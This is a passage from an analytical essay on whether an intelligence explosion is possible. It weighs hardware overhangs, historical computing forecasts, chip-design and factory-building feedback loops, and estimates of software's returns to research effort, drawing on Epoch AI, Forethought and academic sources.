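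The singularity seems robust in these models partly because Moravec kept the assumption that knowledge grows as fast as computing power allows. Finney attacked that assumption, arguing that returns would diminish and that coordinating so many computers and people would waste effort. Another participant in the thread quoted this objection and complained more broadly that exercises like Moravec's try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

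### Hardware that arrives before its program

Cheap hardware could also produce a sudden jump without any such loop. Suppose computation gets cheaper for decades before anyone can write a program that thinks like a person. Once someone writes one, it can immediately run on all the computers that have accumulated. This spare capacity is called a *hardware overhang*.

For example, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second in 2020. If someone had found a program that could do a brain's work with 10^15 operations a second, Fugaku could have run 400 copies of it. If one copy could instead have used the whole machine to think faster, it might have done more than a year's thinking in a day. These are upper limits, since Carlsmith warns that computers may run short of memory, or of the capacity to move data, before they run short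 of raw speed. If the program had been found when the largest machine could perform only 10^15 operations a second, that machine could have run only one copy, at enormous expense.

In an overhang, the jump happens when the necessary software is developed, and the available hardware determines how large the jump is. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect the jump on the date when hardware matches the brain. The overhang grows the longer the software takes to develop.

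How the program is made also matters. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them by hand, and training usually takes far more computation than running the result. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that needs about 10^10 operations to classify one image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Anyone who can afford to train such a system can therefore afford to run it many times, so training creates an overhang of its own. But developers can use cheaper computation for training as soon as they get it, which improves their systems step by step. That leaves less unused capacity for a single breakthrough to exploit than if everyone were waiting for one missing idea.

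### How the forecasts turned out

In 2020, Nvidia's V100, a chip for AI and other heavy computing, performed about 10^14 operations a second and cost about $10,000, according to Carlsmith. So $1,000 bought about 10^13 operations a second. Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^15 for 2020, a hundred times as much, and reaches 10^13 seven years earlier, in 2013. A list of his forecasts published by Computerwoche gives an even higher figure for 2020, 10^16.

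The price of one chip is weak evidence, and consumer graphics cards often provide more computation per dollar than data-centre chips. But the gap is hard to close, because the formula's curve keeps getting steeper. If the best cards offered ten times the V100's computation per dollar in 2020, and that figure then doubled every year, $1,000 would buy about 6 × 10^15 operations a second by 2026, compared with about 10^17 under the formula.

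The less ambitious forecasts did better. A V100 matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, so on that estimate, hardware equal to the brain was available for $10,000 five years earlier than Solomonoff predicted. He had assumed that prices would halve only every four years. On Carlsmith's figure of 10^15, enough V100s to match the brain cost about $100,000 in 2020, which is still within the tenfold error that Solomonoff allowed for in an afterthought to his paper. Moravec's forecast of a $1,000 machine in the 2020s also looks reasonable. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years from the V100's level, the amount available for $1,000 would reach about 8 × 10^13 by 2026, just short of his target.

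None of this hardware reached human-level intelligence through speed alone. Fugaku had the computing power of 20 human brains by Kurzweil's estimate and 4,000 by Moravec's, but in 2020 nobody had a program that could make it do everything a person can do. This is evidence against treating the hardware dates as dates for human-level AI, though neither man quite treated them that way.

Cheap computation made it practical to train large neural networks, and Carlsmith counts it among the key contributors to recent progress in AI. To that extent, Moravec was right that AI improves as researchers get more powerful machines. Copying the brain's design, Kurzweil's favoured way of getting the software, has mattered less so far. He also suggested that computers would learn by reading the world's books and magazines, which is much closer to how today's language models work.

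If Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 proves right, his price curve will explain little of that success. Hardware will have been far more expensive than he assumed, and better programs and much larger budgets will have made up the difference.

### S-curves and chosen milestones

Critics doubted the curve long before it fell behind. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argued that natural growth follows S-curves, and that enthusiasts had mistaken the early part of one for an exponential. The simplest S-curve comes from the equation dX/dt = r × X × (K − X), where K is the upper limit. While X is far below K, K − X hardly changes and growth is almost exactly exponential. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of K, then slows.

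Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but denies that progress as a whole must follow one. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food and space, but he argues that technology makes its own resources, because its tools keep improving and human ingenuity and changing markets keep producing new options. He accepts that matter and energy set an ultimate limit on computation, but doesn't expect anyone to approach it this century.

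Modis (2011), who had studied such successions of S-curves, answered in *There Will Be No Singularity* that they include periods of slow growth while the next technology develops. Kurzweil's shortfall fits this pattern better than it fits his own prediction that another technology would promptly take over from Moore's law. AI chips in 2026 are still integrated circuits, though manufacturers stack some parts in three dimensions. A lull undermines dates like 2045, which allow no time for one, but it doesn't show that progress will stop.

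Other critics object to Kurzweil's choice of examples. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* says he leaves out many technologies that have broken the law of accelerating returns. *Googling the Future* accuses him of turning trends that may be temporary and local into a metaphysical principle, and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann has criticised the leap from past growth to a Singularity. These objections weaken the general law more than the forecast for computing, which has its own data, so someone could accept that aircraft stopped getting faster and still expect chips to improve.

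The general law also rests on a much longer history of shrinking gaps between major milestones, from the first cells to *Homo sapiens* to the World Wide Web. Modis collected lists of these milestones from thirteen sources and assumed that the shorter the gap before the next milestone, the greater the jump in complexity. An S-curve fitted the data best and, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, put the peak rate of change at around 1990. Sandberg recounts that Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of change was doubling every decade. Modis objected to Kurzweil's method and to treating the lists as independent.

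We can't use data that support both conclusions to choose between them. Sandberg adds that people know more about recent events and find them more dramatic, which makes milestones seem to crowd together near the present. He also describes an equation for "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking, that is based on five data points and converges on 2053.

Twenty years after his first forecast, Modis tried a more direct test. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he calculated that an exponential trend would have produced milestones of cosmic importance in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He saw none, which fits his S-curve's prediction that the next would come in about 2033. This test is fairer than fitting curves to the past, but its result depends on who decides what counts as a milestone. An enthusiast could count the deep-learning advances of the 2010s. Modis also expects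 that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, which many futurists would take as support for their own view.

Sandberg doubts that plots of this kind can support or refute an intelligence explosion, which would be a new process rather than the continuation of an old one.

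## Can better chips speed up the making of better chips?

Better chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades. Nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand, so designers use software to place and check them, and the software runs faster on each new generation of computers. Chan and colleagues give this as an example of a feedback loop in an ordinary technology. The loop has never accelerated out of control, because people still had to do most of the thinking and factories still had to make each chip. For the hardware route to reach a tipping point, AI would have to take over the thinking, and perhaps the factories too.

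### Better chips, more chips and more money

News about the growth of AI computing usually merges three trends: engineers design chips that do more per dollar or per watt, factories make more chips, and companies spend more on them. These trends could feed back in different ways. Better designs require ideas, which AI might supply. Making more chips requires factories, machines and electricity, and increased spending requires customers or investors.

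The computing power of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, has grown through both better chips and more chips. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the AI research institute Epoch AI, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore only about 20 per cent more powerful, and the rest of the increase came from shipping more of them.

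*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured the same thing for the leading AI clusters, which are large groups of chips working together at one site. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* covers the whole market up to late 2026. The first six rows below come from Pilz and the last two from Epoch.

| What grew | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the leading clusters | 2019–2025 | 2.5 times |
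| Number of chips in them | 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
| Performance of each chip | 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
| Cost of their hardware | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times |
| Electrical power they need | 2019–2025 | 2.0 times |
| Their computation per watt | 2019–2025 | 1.34 times |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Computation per dollar | since 2023 | 1.49 times |

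Better chips and more chips seem to have contributed equally to the growth in the clusters' computing power, but better chips also cost more. Nvidia's best AI chip sold for $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022. The computing power of leading clusters grew 2.5 times a year while their cost grew 1.9 times, so computation per dollar grew only about 1.3 times a year. Measured in doublings, extra spending supplied 0.9 of the 1.3 doublings a year, or about 70 per cent of the growth.

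The result is similar for the whole market. If the computing power sold grows 2.5 times a year and the amount each dollar buys grows 1.49 times, spending must be growing about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports the same rate, 70 per cent a year, for capital spending by the largest cloud companies. On these figures, growth in spending accounts for a little under 60 per cent of the doublings in computing power sold.

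Even that may overstate the chips' contribution, because the figure of 1.49 depends heavily on one change of product. Computation per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the trend since the early 2010s at a doubling every 2.5 years, or about 1.3 times a year. Some of that growth came from using fewer bits for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, which leaves little or no room to go lower.

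Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch gives two different figures, 40 per cent a year and a doubling every 2.7 years (29 per cent a year). Pilz and colleagues found 34 per cent a year.

Counting arithmetic operations can also understate real gains. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. The agent measure includes memory and communication between chips, which often limit how fast an AI system can work. In a loop where AI does the research, the capacity to run AI researchers is arguably the better measure.

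Spending has its own feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more chips. The AI company Anthropic's revenue rose from $9 billion a year to $30 billion a year in the first quarter of 2026. Solomonoff left this loop out of his equations by fixing the budget. The loop is fast while AI is a small part of the economy, but total spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies use most of the world's AI compute, they could keep quadrupling theirs each year only if spending more than doubled each year. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks growth like that would be feasible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

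Growth in the computing power of new AI chips peaked at roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has since slowed to 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI finds signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Whether better chips can speed up the making of better chips depends mainly on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this for Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at 35 per cent a year because the industry kept adding researchers. Research productivity meanwhile fell by 6.8 per cent a year, according to the American Economic Association's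 *A dearth of ideas* (2020).

An 18-fold rise sounds like strong evidence against a runaway, until one asks how much better the chips became in return:

1. If research productivity falls by 6.8 per cent a year, the effort needed rises 18-fold in a little over 40 years, which fits the period from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s.
2. Growth of 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, doubles density every two years. That makes about 21 doublings.
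3. Multiplying 1.15 by itself 21 times gives about 18. So each doubling took about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, running on a fixed number of chips that double in performance each time density doubles. Each doubling then provides twice as many researchers, while the next doubling needs only 15 per cent more research. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes 1.15 years, the third takes about eight months, and infinitely many would take 4.7 years in total. In the simplest model, where ideas don't get harder to find, the total is four years, so diminishing returns of this size would barely slow the loop.

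The 18-fold increase in research effort is 4.2 doublings, and it produced about 21 doublings of density. The returns to research effort, r, are therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Diminishing returns alone would have stopped the acceleration only if each doubling of density had taken twice as much effort as the last, and 21 doublings would then have needed a two-millionfold increase in effort.

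This calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.5, the loop still accelerates, with each doubling taking about 76 per cent as long as the last, but the total time rises to a little over eight years.

Measuring performance instead of density makes little difference. If performance doubled only every 2.5 years over the same period, there were about 17 doublings, and each took about 19 per cent more effort than the one before. A bigger problem is that Bloom and colleagues' "effective number of researchers" is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so it includes laboratories, machines and test runs as well as people. AI could replace the people cheaply, but chipmakers would still have to pay for the test runs and wait for the results.

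Past returns may not continue either, especially as transistors approach the size of atoms. Still, returns would have to get several times worse to stop a fully automated loop, so the case against a chip explosion depends mostly on whether the loop can be fully automated.

### What AI has done for chip design

The best-known attempt to automate chip design is Google's AlphaChip. It works on floorplanning, the step in which engineers decide where to put a chip's large blocks, such as memory, so that the wires between them are short and don't crowd together. The system places the blocks one at a time, then gets a score based on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. Over many attempts, it learns which placements score well. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) reported that the system could produce a layout in under six hours that was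 as good as or better than one that took human engineers months.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues disputed this in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They rebuilt the method and found that commercial software and an older technique, simulated annealing, usually did better. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements and occasionally accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics hadn't trained the system on earlier chips before testing it and had given it far too little computing power. The journal *Nature* investigated the original paper and published an addendum, but did not retract it.

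Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of TPUs, and says that it shortened the wires on one of them, Trillium, by about 6 per cent compared with human layouts. That is useful, but even if Google is right on every disputed point, AlphaChip improves only one step in chip design, floorplanning. Older software was already doing much of that step, and whether AlphaChip beats it is disputed.

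AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, is more general. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe how language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The system proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU, and Google's engineers checked and adopted the change. It also cut the training time of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on, by 1 per cent, and recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources by scheduling jobs better.

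These gains do create a feedback loop, since AI is improving the computers that run AI, but they are very small compared with what the industry achieves by buying chips. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate it grows by 0.7 per cent in less than three days.

Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to have AI design the chips that future AI will run on. Investors valued the company at $4 billion in early 2026, but it has yet to show that AI can design a leading chip from start to finish.

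### How long one round takes

Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide by the AI policy think tank IAPS. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD have tens of thousands of employees. So there is a lot of design work that AI could take over.

Manufacturing comes next. In its estimates of chip supply, Epoch AI assumes that a chip's logic, the part that does the calculating, goes into production about 12 weeks before the finished chip is sold, and its packaging and memory about 8 weeks before. In early 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months after delivery to get its hardware working, but by the end of the year it needed only weeks.

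Suppose one round consists of 12 months of design, three of manufacturing and three of installation. If AI did the design instantly, a round would fall from 18 months to six, making progress three times as fast. Any further speedup would require changing the other steps. If installation took only two weeks, instant design would cut the round from about 15 and a half months to three and a half, making progress between four and five times as fast. Both estimates are optimistic, because designers often find faults in the first chips from the factory and must wait again for corrected ones.

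If every six-month round doubled performance, chips would improve fourfold each year and a thousandfold in five years. People would find it very hard to keep up. But the loop would not be singular by Ord's first condition, because its rounds couldn't keep getting shorter.

A finished design also takes time to spread, because new chips make up only part of the world's supply and researchers keep using the old ones. Epoch AI found that, since Nvidia's V100, the median time between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. If most AI researchers in the loop run on chips that are two or three years old, a new design speeds them up only gradually. Replacing all the chips at once would solve this, but it would take far more money and factory capacity.

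The slowest rounds involve new factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. In 2022 the company put the cost of two plants on the site at $40 billion. AI that only designs better chips can avoid this wait as long as existing factories can make its designs. But much of the progress behind Moore's law came from new manufacturing processes, which need new machines and often new plants. For this reason, Chan and colleagues expect hardware improvements to depend on "years-long manufacturing and construction cycles", and concentrate on software.

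### Memory, electricity and heat

A shortage of parts can also leave a chip factory idle. The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic fast enough to keep it busy. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of this memory, and in late 2025 its supply was perhaps the tightest limit on production. An executive at Micron called the gap between supply and demand the largest he had seen in 25 years. Doubling the speed of the logic would help little if the new design also needed twice as much memory bandwidth and nobody could supply it. TSMC and the memory makers also depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest details on silicon.

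The computation AI chips deliver per watt and per dollar has improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips needs about as many watts as it did years ago, and doubling spending roughly doubles the demand for power. Colossus, the leading cluster in March 2025, used 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends continued, the leading cluster of June 2030 would use 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, and that power was the most likely obstacle. Companies could partly avoid it by spreading one training run over several sites.

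The obstacle has not yet stopped the largest data centres from growing. By late 2026 the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, had the computing power of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly seven times as much as its predecessor had 20 months earlier. At the trend rate in Pilz's data, the increase over those 20 months would have been less than fivefold.

Electricity turns into heat, and heat has shaped chip design since about 2005. Until then the industry relied on a rule that Robert Dennard and other engineers at IBM published in 1974. When designers shrink a transistor, they can lower its voltage in proportion, so a square millimetre of chip gives off the same heat however many transistors it contains. Designers could therefore pack in more transistors and also run them faster. This *Dennard scaling* ended when any further cut in voltage would have let too much current leak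 through transistors that were supposed to be off. An H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, a speed some desktop computers had passed by 2001.

Chips have kept improving since then mainly by doing more things at once. Such chips are better at running twice as many AI researchers than at making one think twice as fast. The slower calculation above, which allows for duplicated work, is therefore more realistic than the simplest models of the hardware loop, in which each new chip makes the researchers think faster.

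The end of Dennard scaling also slowed gains in energy efficiency. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, report that computation per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, but every 2.7 years after that. They also asked how much more efficient CMOS, the kind of circuit in nearly all of today's chips, could become. They started from Landauer's principle, which says that losing information must release a minimum amount of heat. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 doesn't show which of the three other pairs of inputs it received. At room temperature, losing one bit of information must release at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat.

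Real circuits need much more energy than that. A transistor needs ten to a hundred times as much to hold a bit reliably, a calculation uses many transistors, and the chip must also charge the wires that carry signals between them. From these energy requirements, Ho and colleagues estimated a ceiling about 200 times as high as the efficiency of chips at the time. They aimed only to get within a factor of ten because some inputs were very uncertain. For example, they put the number of transistors that must switch in each calculation between 30 and 3,000.

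A 200-fold improvement requires between seven and eight doublings, which would take about 20 years at one doubling every 2.7 years. In the six-month loop described above, it would take less than four years, so a chip explosion could be very fast but end quickly.

One known way past the 200-fold ceiling is reversible computing, in which a circuit never discards information, so its inputs can always be worked out from its outputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calls this the only way around Landauer's limit and says there is no known fundamental minimum on the energy it uses. Ho and colleagues left it out of their estimate because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially. An AI that far surpassed human engineers might manage that, so the ceiling applies only to today's kind of chip.

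### Robots that build factories

Landauer's limit restricts how much computation can be done per joule, but more factories and power plants could keep total compute growing after chips stopped improving. This is the idea behind the third feedback loop in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill.

In their chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In their chip-production loop, AI and robots also build the factories, the machines inside them and more robots. They call software and chip technology together an "AI-technology" intelligence explosion, and all three loops a "full-stack" one. They expect both to start more gradually than an explosion in software alone, but think both could still happen if the software loop stalled. They also think effective compute, meaning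 compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms running on it, could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. The 200-fold ceiling on current chips allows little more than two orders of magnitude, so nearly all of that growth would have to come from better software, new kinds of computer and vastly more energy.

Unlike the other loops, the production loop doesn't need new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories with the same designs, so the diminishing returns in Bloom's data don't apply. But its growth exponent p is only 1, which gives steady exponential growth. The growth rate would rise only if the robots and factories also became better or quicker to build, and that would take research, which does have diminishing returns.

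In a companion essay, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimate that if AI could do all the mental work, robots and the factories that make them could double in number about once a year with present physical technology. They think nanotechnology could eventually cut the doubling time to days or weeks.

A doubling every year would be extraordinary for an economy, but the computing power of new AI chips already doubles every nine months. That growth depends on taking money, electricity and workers from the rest of the economy, so it must slow down as AI becomes a large part of the whole. Robots that built everything they needed, including power plants, would enlarge the economy. The production loop could therefore matter most for keeping up the present pace much longer.

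Whether a year is realistic depends on the slowest step in production. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and TSMC's first Arizona plant took more than three. One of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines weighs about 150 tonnes and contains parts from a long chain of specialised suppliers. If robots doubled every year but these machines doubled only every four, chip production would grow at the slower rate. Mines, permits and power lines could cause similar delays.

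Davidson and Hadshar could reply that present building times reflect human habits as well as physics. xAI, which built Colossus, says it got the first 100,000 chips running in 122 days by moving into an existing factory building. Robots could work through the night, and AI managers might coordinate thousands of suppliers much better than people do. A chip plant could therefore probably be built in less than the present two or three years, but these improvements don't bring the time close to weeks. To support a figure of weeks, the essay relies partly on living things that reproduce quickly, but they grow from simple nutrients and don't have to make advanced chips. Robots that need such chips would require manufacturing methods that nobody has yet invented to reproduce that quickly.

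## How could software improve itself without new hardware?

A company can run a better AI program on the chips it already owns, while a better chip design is of no use until a factory makes the chips. On the software route, AI systems do the research that improves AI. The same hardware can then run more of these AI researchers, or better ones, so the cycle can repeat without new construction.

### From seed AI to automated research staff

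Yudkowsky first argued for runaway improvement on the basis of hardware, in a 1996 essay about computers designing ever faster computers, which Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity* (2010). He later stopped defending that argument and turned to software. By 2001 he was writing about "seed AI", a program that would understand its own design well enough to rewrite it, then use its improved abilities to do so again. Ord traces the term *recursive self-improvement* to Yudkowsky's work of that year, and applies it both to an AI that edits its own files and to one that builds a new system from scratch. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what returns such an AI would get from using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. The number r, the returns to research effort, is a later attempt to measure something similar.

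The philosopher David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion has three premises: people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow, and AI far more intelligent still will soon follow that, unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers expects them to use an *extendible* method, meaning one they can improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain into a computer might not be extendible either, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. But if people reach human-level AI by training a program, they can probably improve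 the training.

Today's methods are extendible in this sense, though much of the progress has relied on more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes the language model GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 largely babbled. The software route therefore needs a stronger premise than Chalmers's, namely that the method can keep being extended on a fixed stock of chips.

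Eth and Davidson imagine a workforce of AI systems rather than a program that rewrites itself. These systems can do every job a remote research worker does at a leading AI company. Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant and ask whether progress would speed up or fizzle out. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, make much the same argument. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote that paper, so its agreement with theirs isn't independent confirmation.

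### One round of the loop

A round goes like this:

1. AI systems suggest changes to the way a company builds AI, write the code and test the changes in experiments.
2. Some of the changes work. They might make training cheaper, provide better training data, reduce the computation a finished system needs, or introduce a new method altogether.
3. The company uses the gains on its existing chips. If each AI researcher needs half the computation, the company can run twice as many. If training needs half the computation, the company can train a more capable researcher for the same cost.
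4. The larger or better workforce does the next round.

OpenAI has used efficiency gains in both ways. Eth and Davidson note that GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a cheaper and faster GPT-3.5, whereas GPT-4 could do things GPT-3.5 couldn't. Developers were much more excited by GPT-4, which suggests that counting copies misses much of the value of better software.

Step 3 makes the software loop much quicker than the hardware loop. A trained AI system is a set of files, so once a company has one better AI researcher, it can load copies onto all its chips, and every copy starts with the same skills. A better chip takes years to design, make and spread. Among software improvements, a more efficient way of running a model helps as soon as engineers install it, but a better training method helps only after the next training run.

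Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show when the loop speeds up. It starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is about 0.6 in the first, below the threshold of 1, and about 1.7 in the second.

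Software could improve dramatically even if progress slows. Suppose AI has just taken over all the research and the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. If r is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 8 days, and the level of software in the model becomes infinite in less than three months.

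### How many researchers one company could run

Chan and colleagues estimate that the computers of a single leading company could already support an AI workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers, if AI of that quality existed. The calculation uses *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models read and write:

1. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day.
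2. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so 500,000 tokens stand for one researcher's working day.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers.
4. The number of tokens in a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. But the estimate counts all the computing power OpenAI has for running its models, which would leave none for its customers. It also assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

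The assumption about how much computing each AI researcher needs is the more doubtful one. Recent models do better when they think for longer, so the first AI to match top researchers might have to think for a very long time to do it. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which it needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. If the factor were 2,000, the number of AI researchers would fall from 20 million to 10,000, not many more than the companies already employ.

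Efficiency gains would then enlarge this workforce, perhaps quickly. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of performance from a language model has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for 100 times as many AI researchers after eight months to two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But some of the fall in price came from cheaper hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer.

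### How fast AI software improves

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to a given level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a 2- to 6-fold improvement a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale of ability and finds about a 6-fold improvement a year. Among models with the best algorithms of their time, the improvement is about 9-fold a year, with estimates ranging from 3- to 40-fold.

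In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who worked on several of these estimates, guesses that software improves 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Over five years, a 2-fold annual improvement would compound to a factor of 32, and a 50-fold one to about 300 million.

One reason for the wide range is that companies publish little about how they train their models. A simple estimate, which compares the training compute of two similarly capable models, can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 5-fold improvement every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. Statistical estimates based on many systems avoid this problem but depend on other assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed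 that all companies have equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make its estimate of the growth rate up to nine times too high.

Another reason is that some gains come from better data, which can hide part of the compute involved. A small model called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the ability of a larger model, BERT, while using 3 per cent of the training compute, because it learned from BERT's output. If researchers count only the compute that trained DistilBERT, they record a more than thirtyfold gain, even though somebody had to train BERT first. Most estimates could also be too low because they leave out much of the progress in *post-training*, the stage in which developers teach an already trained model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

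Some measured progress may come from larger training runs rather than new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage in these experiments was about 6-fold in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26-fold in one thirty times as large. So companies gain more from the Transformer as they use more compute for training, even if nobody invents anything new. At the scale of 2023 training runs, the paper attributes 72 per cent of the gains, measured in doublings, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

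The largest experiments in the paper used about 10^18 operations, so its conclusions about models trained with 10^23 depend on extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. If those conclusions are roughly right, much of the software progress of the past decade needed growing compute and would have been slower on a fixed stock of chips.

Training a model and running it can also become more efficient at different rates. In the toy model, the number of researchers depends on how much compute each one takes to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the compute needed to get a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. That estimate is based on the prices of a few openly available models over a short period.

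### Estimates of the returns to research effort

These rates alone can't show whether the loop would speed up, because companies have also been hiring more researchers every year. If research effort grows as fast as software improves, r is 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI. They measured research effort by the number of papers published each year, and output by existing estimates of software progress. They then calculated the values of λ and β, the exponents for duplicated effort and for ideas getting harder to find, that best explain the output. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho had used the same kind of model for computer chess in 2024. The table also includes the newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which is based mainly on the efficiency of running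 models, with effort measured by the growth of AI companies' staff.

| Area | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | at least 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
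| Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | *Efficiency vs Capability* |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals for Ho and Whitfill and 95 per cent intervals for the other two. Only the range for language models in the first row lies entirely above 1, and it covers only the uncertainty within the model used to estimate it. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from others. The Transformer's connections between layers, for example, owe much to work in computer vision. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

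They also tried a more direct measure of effort, OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while software for language models improved about 3-fold. If compute counts for two-thirds of the research effort and staff for one-third, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, so r is just below 1.

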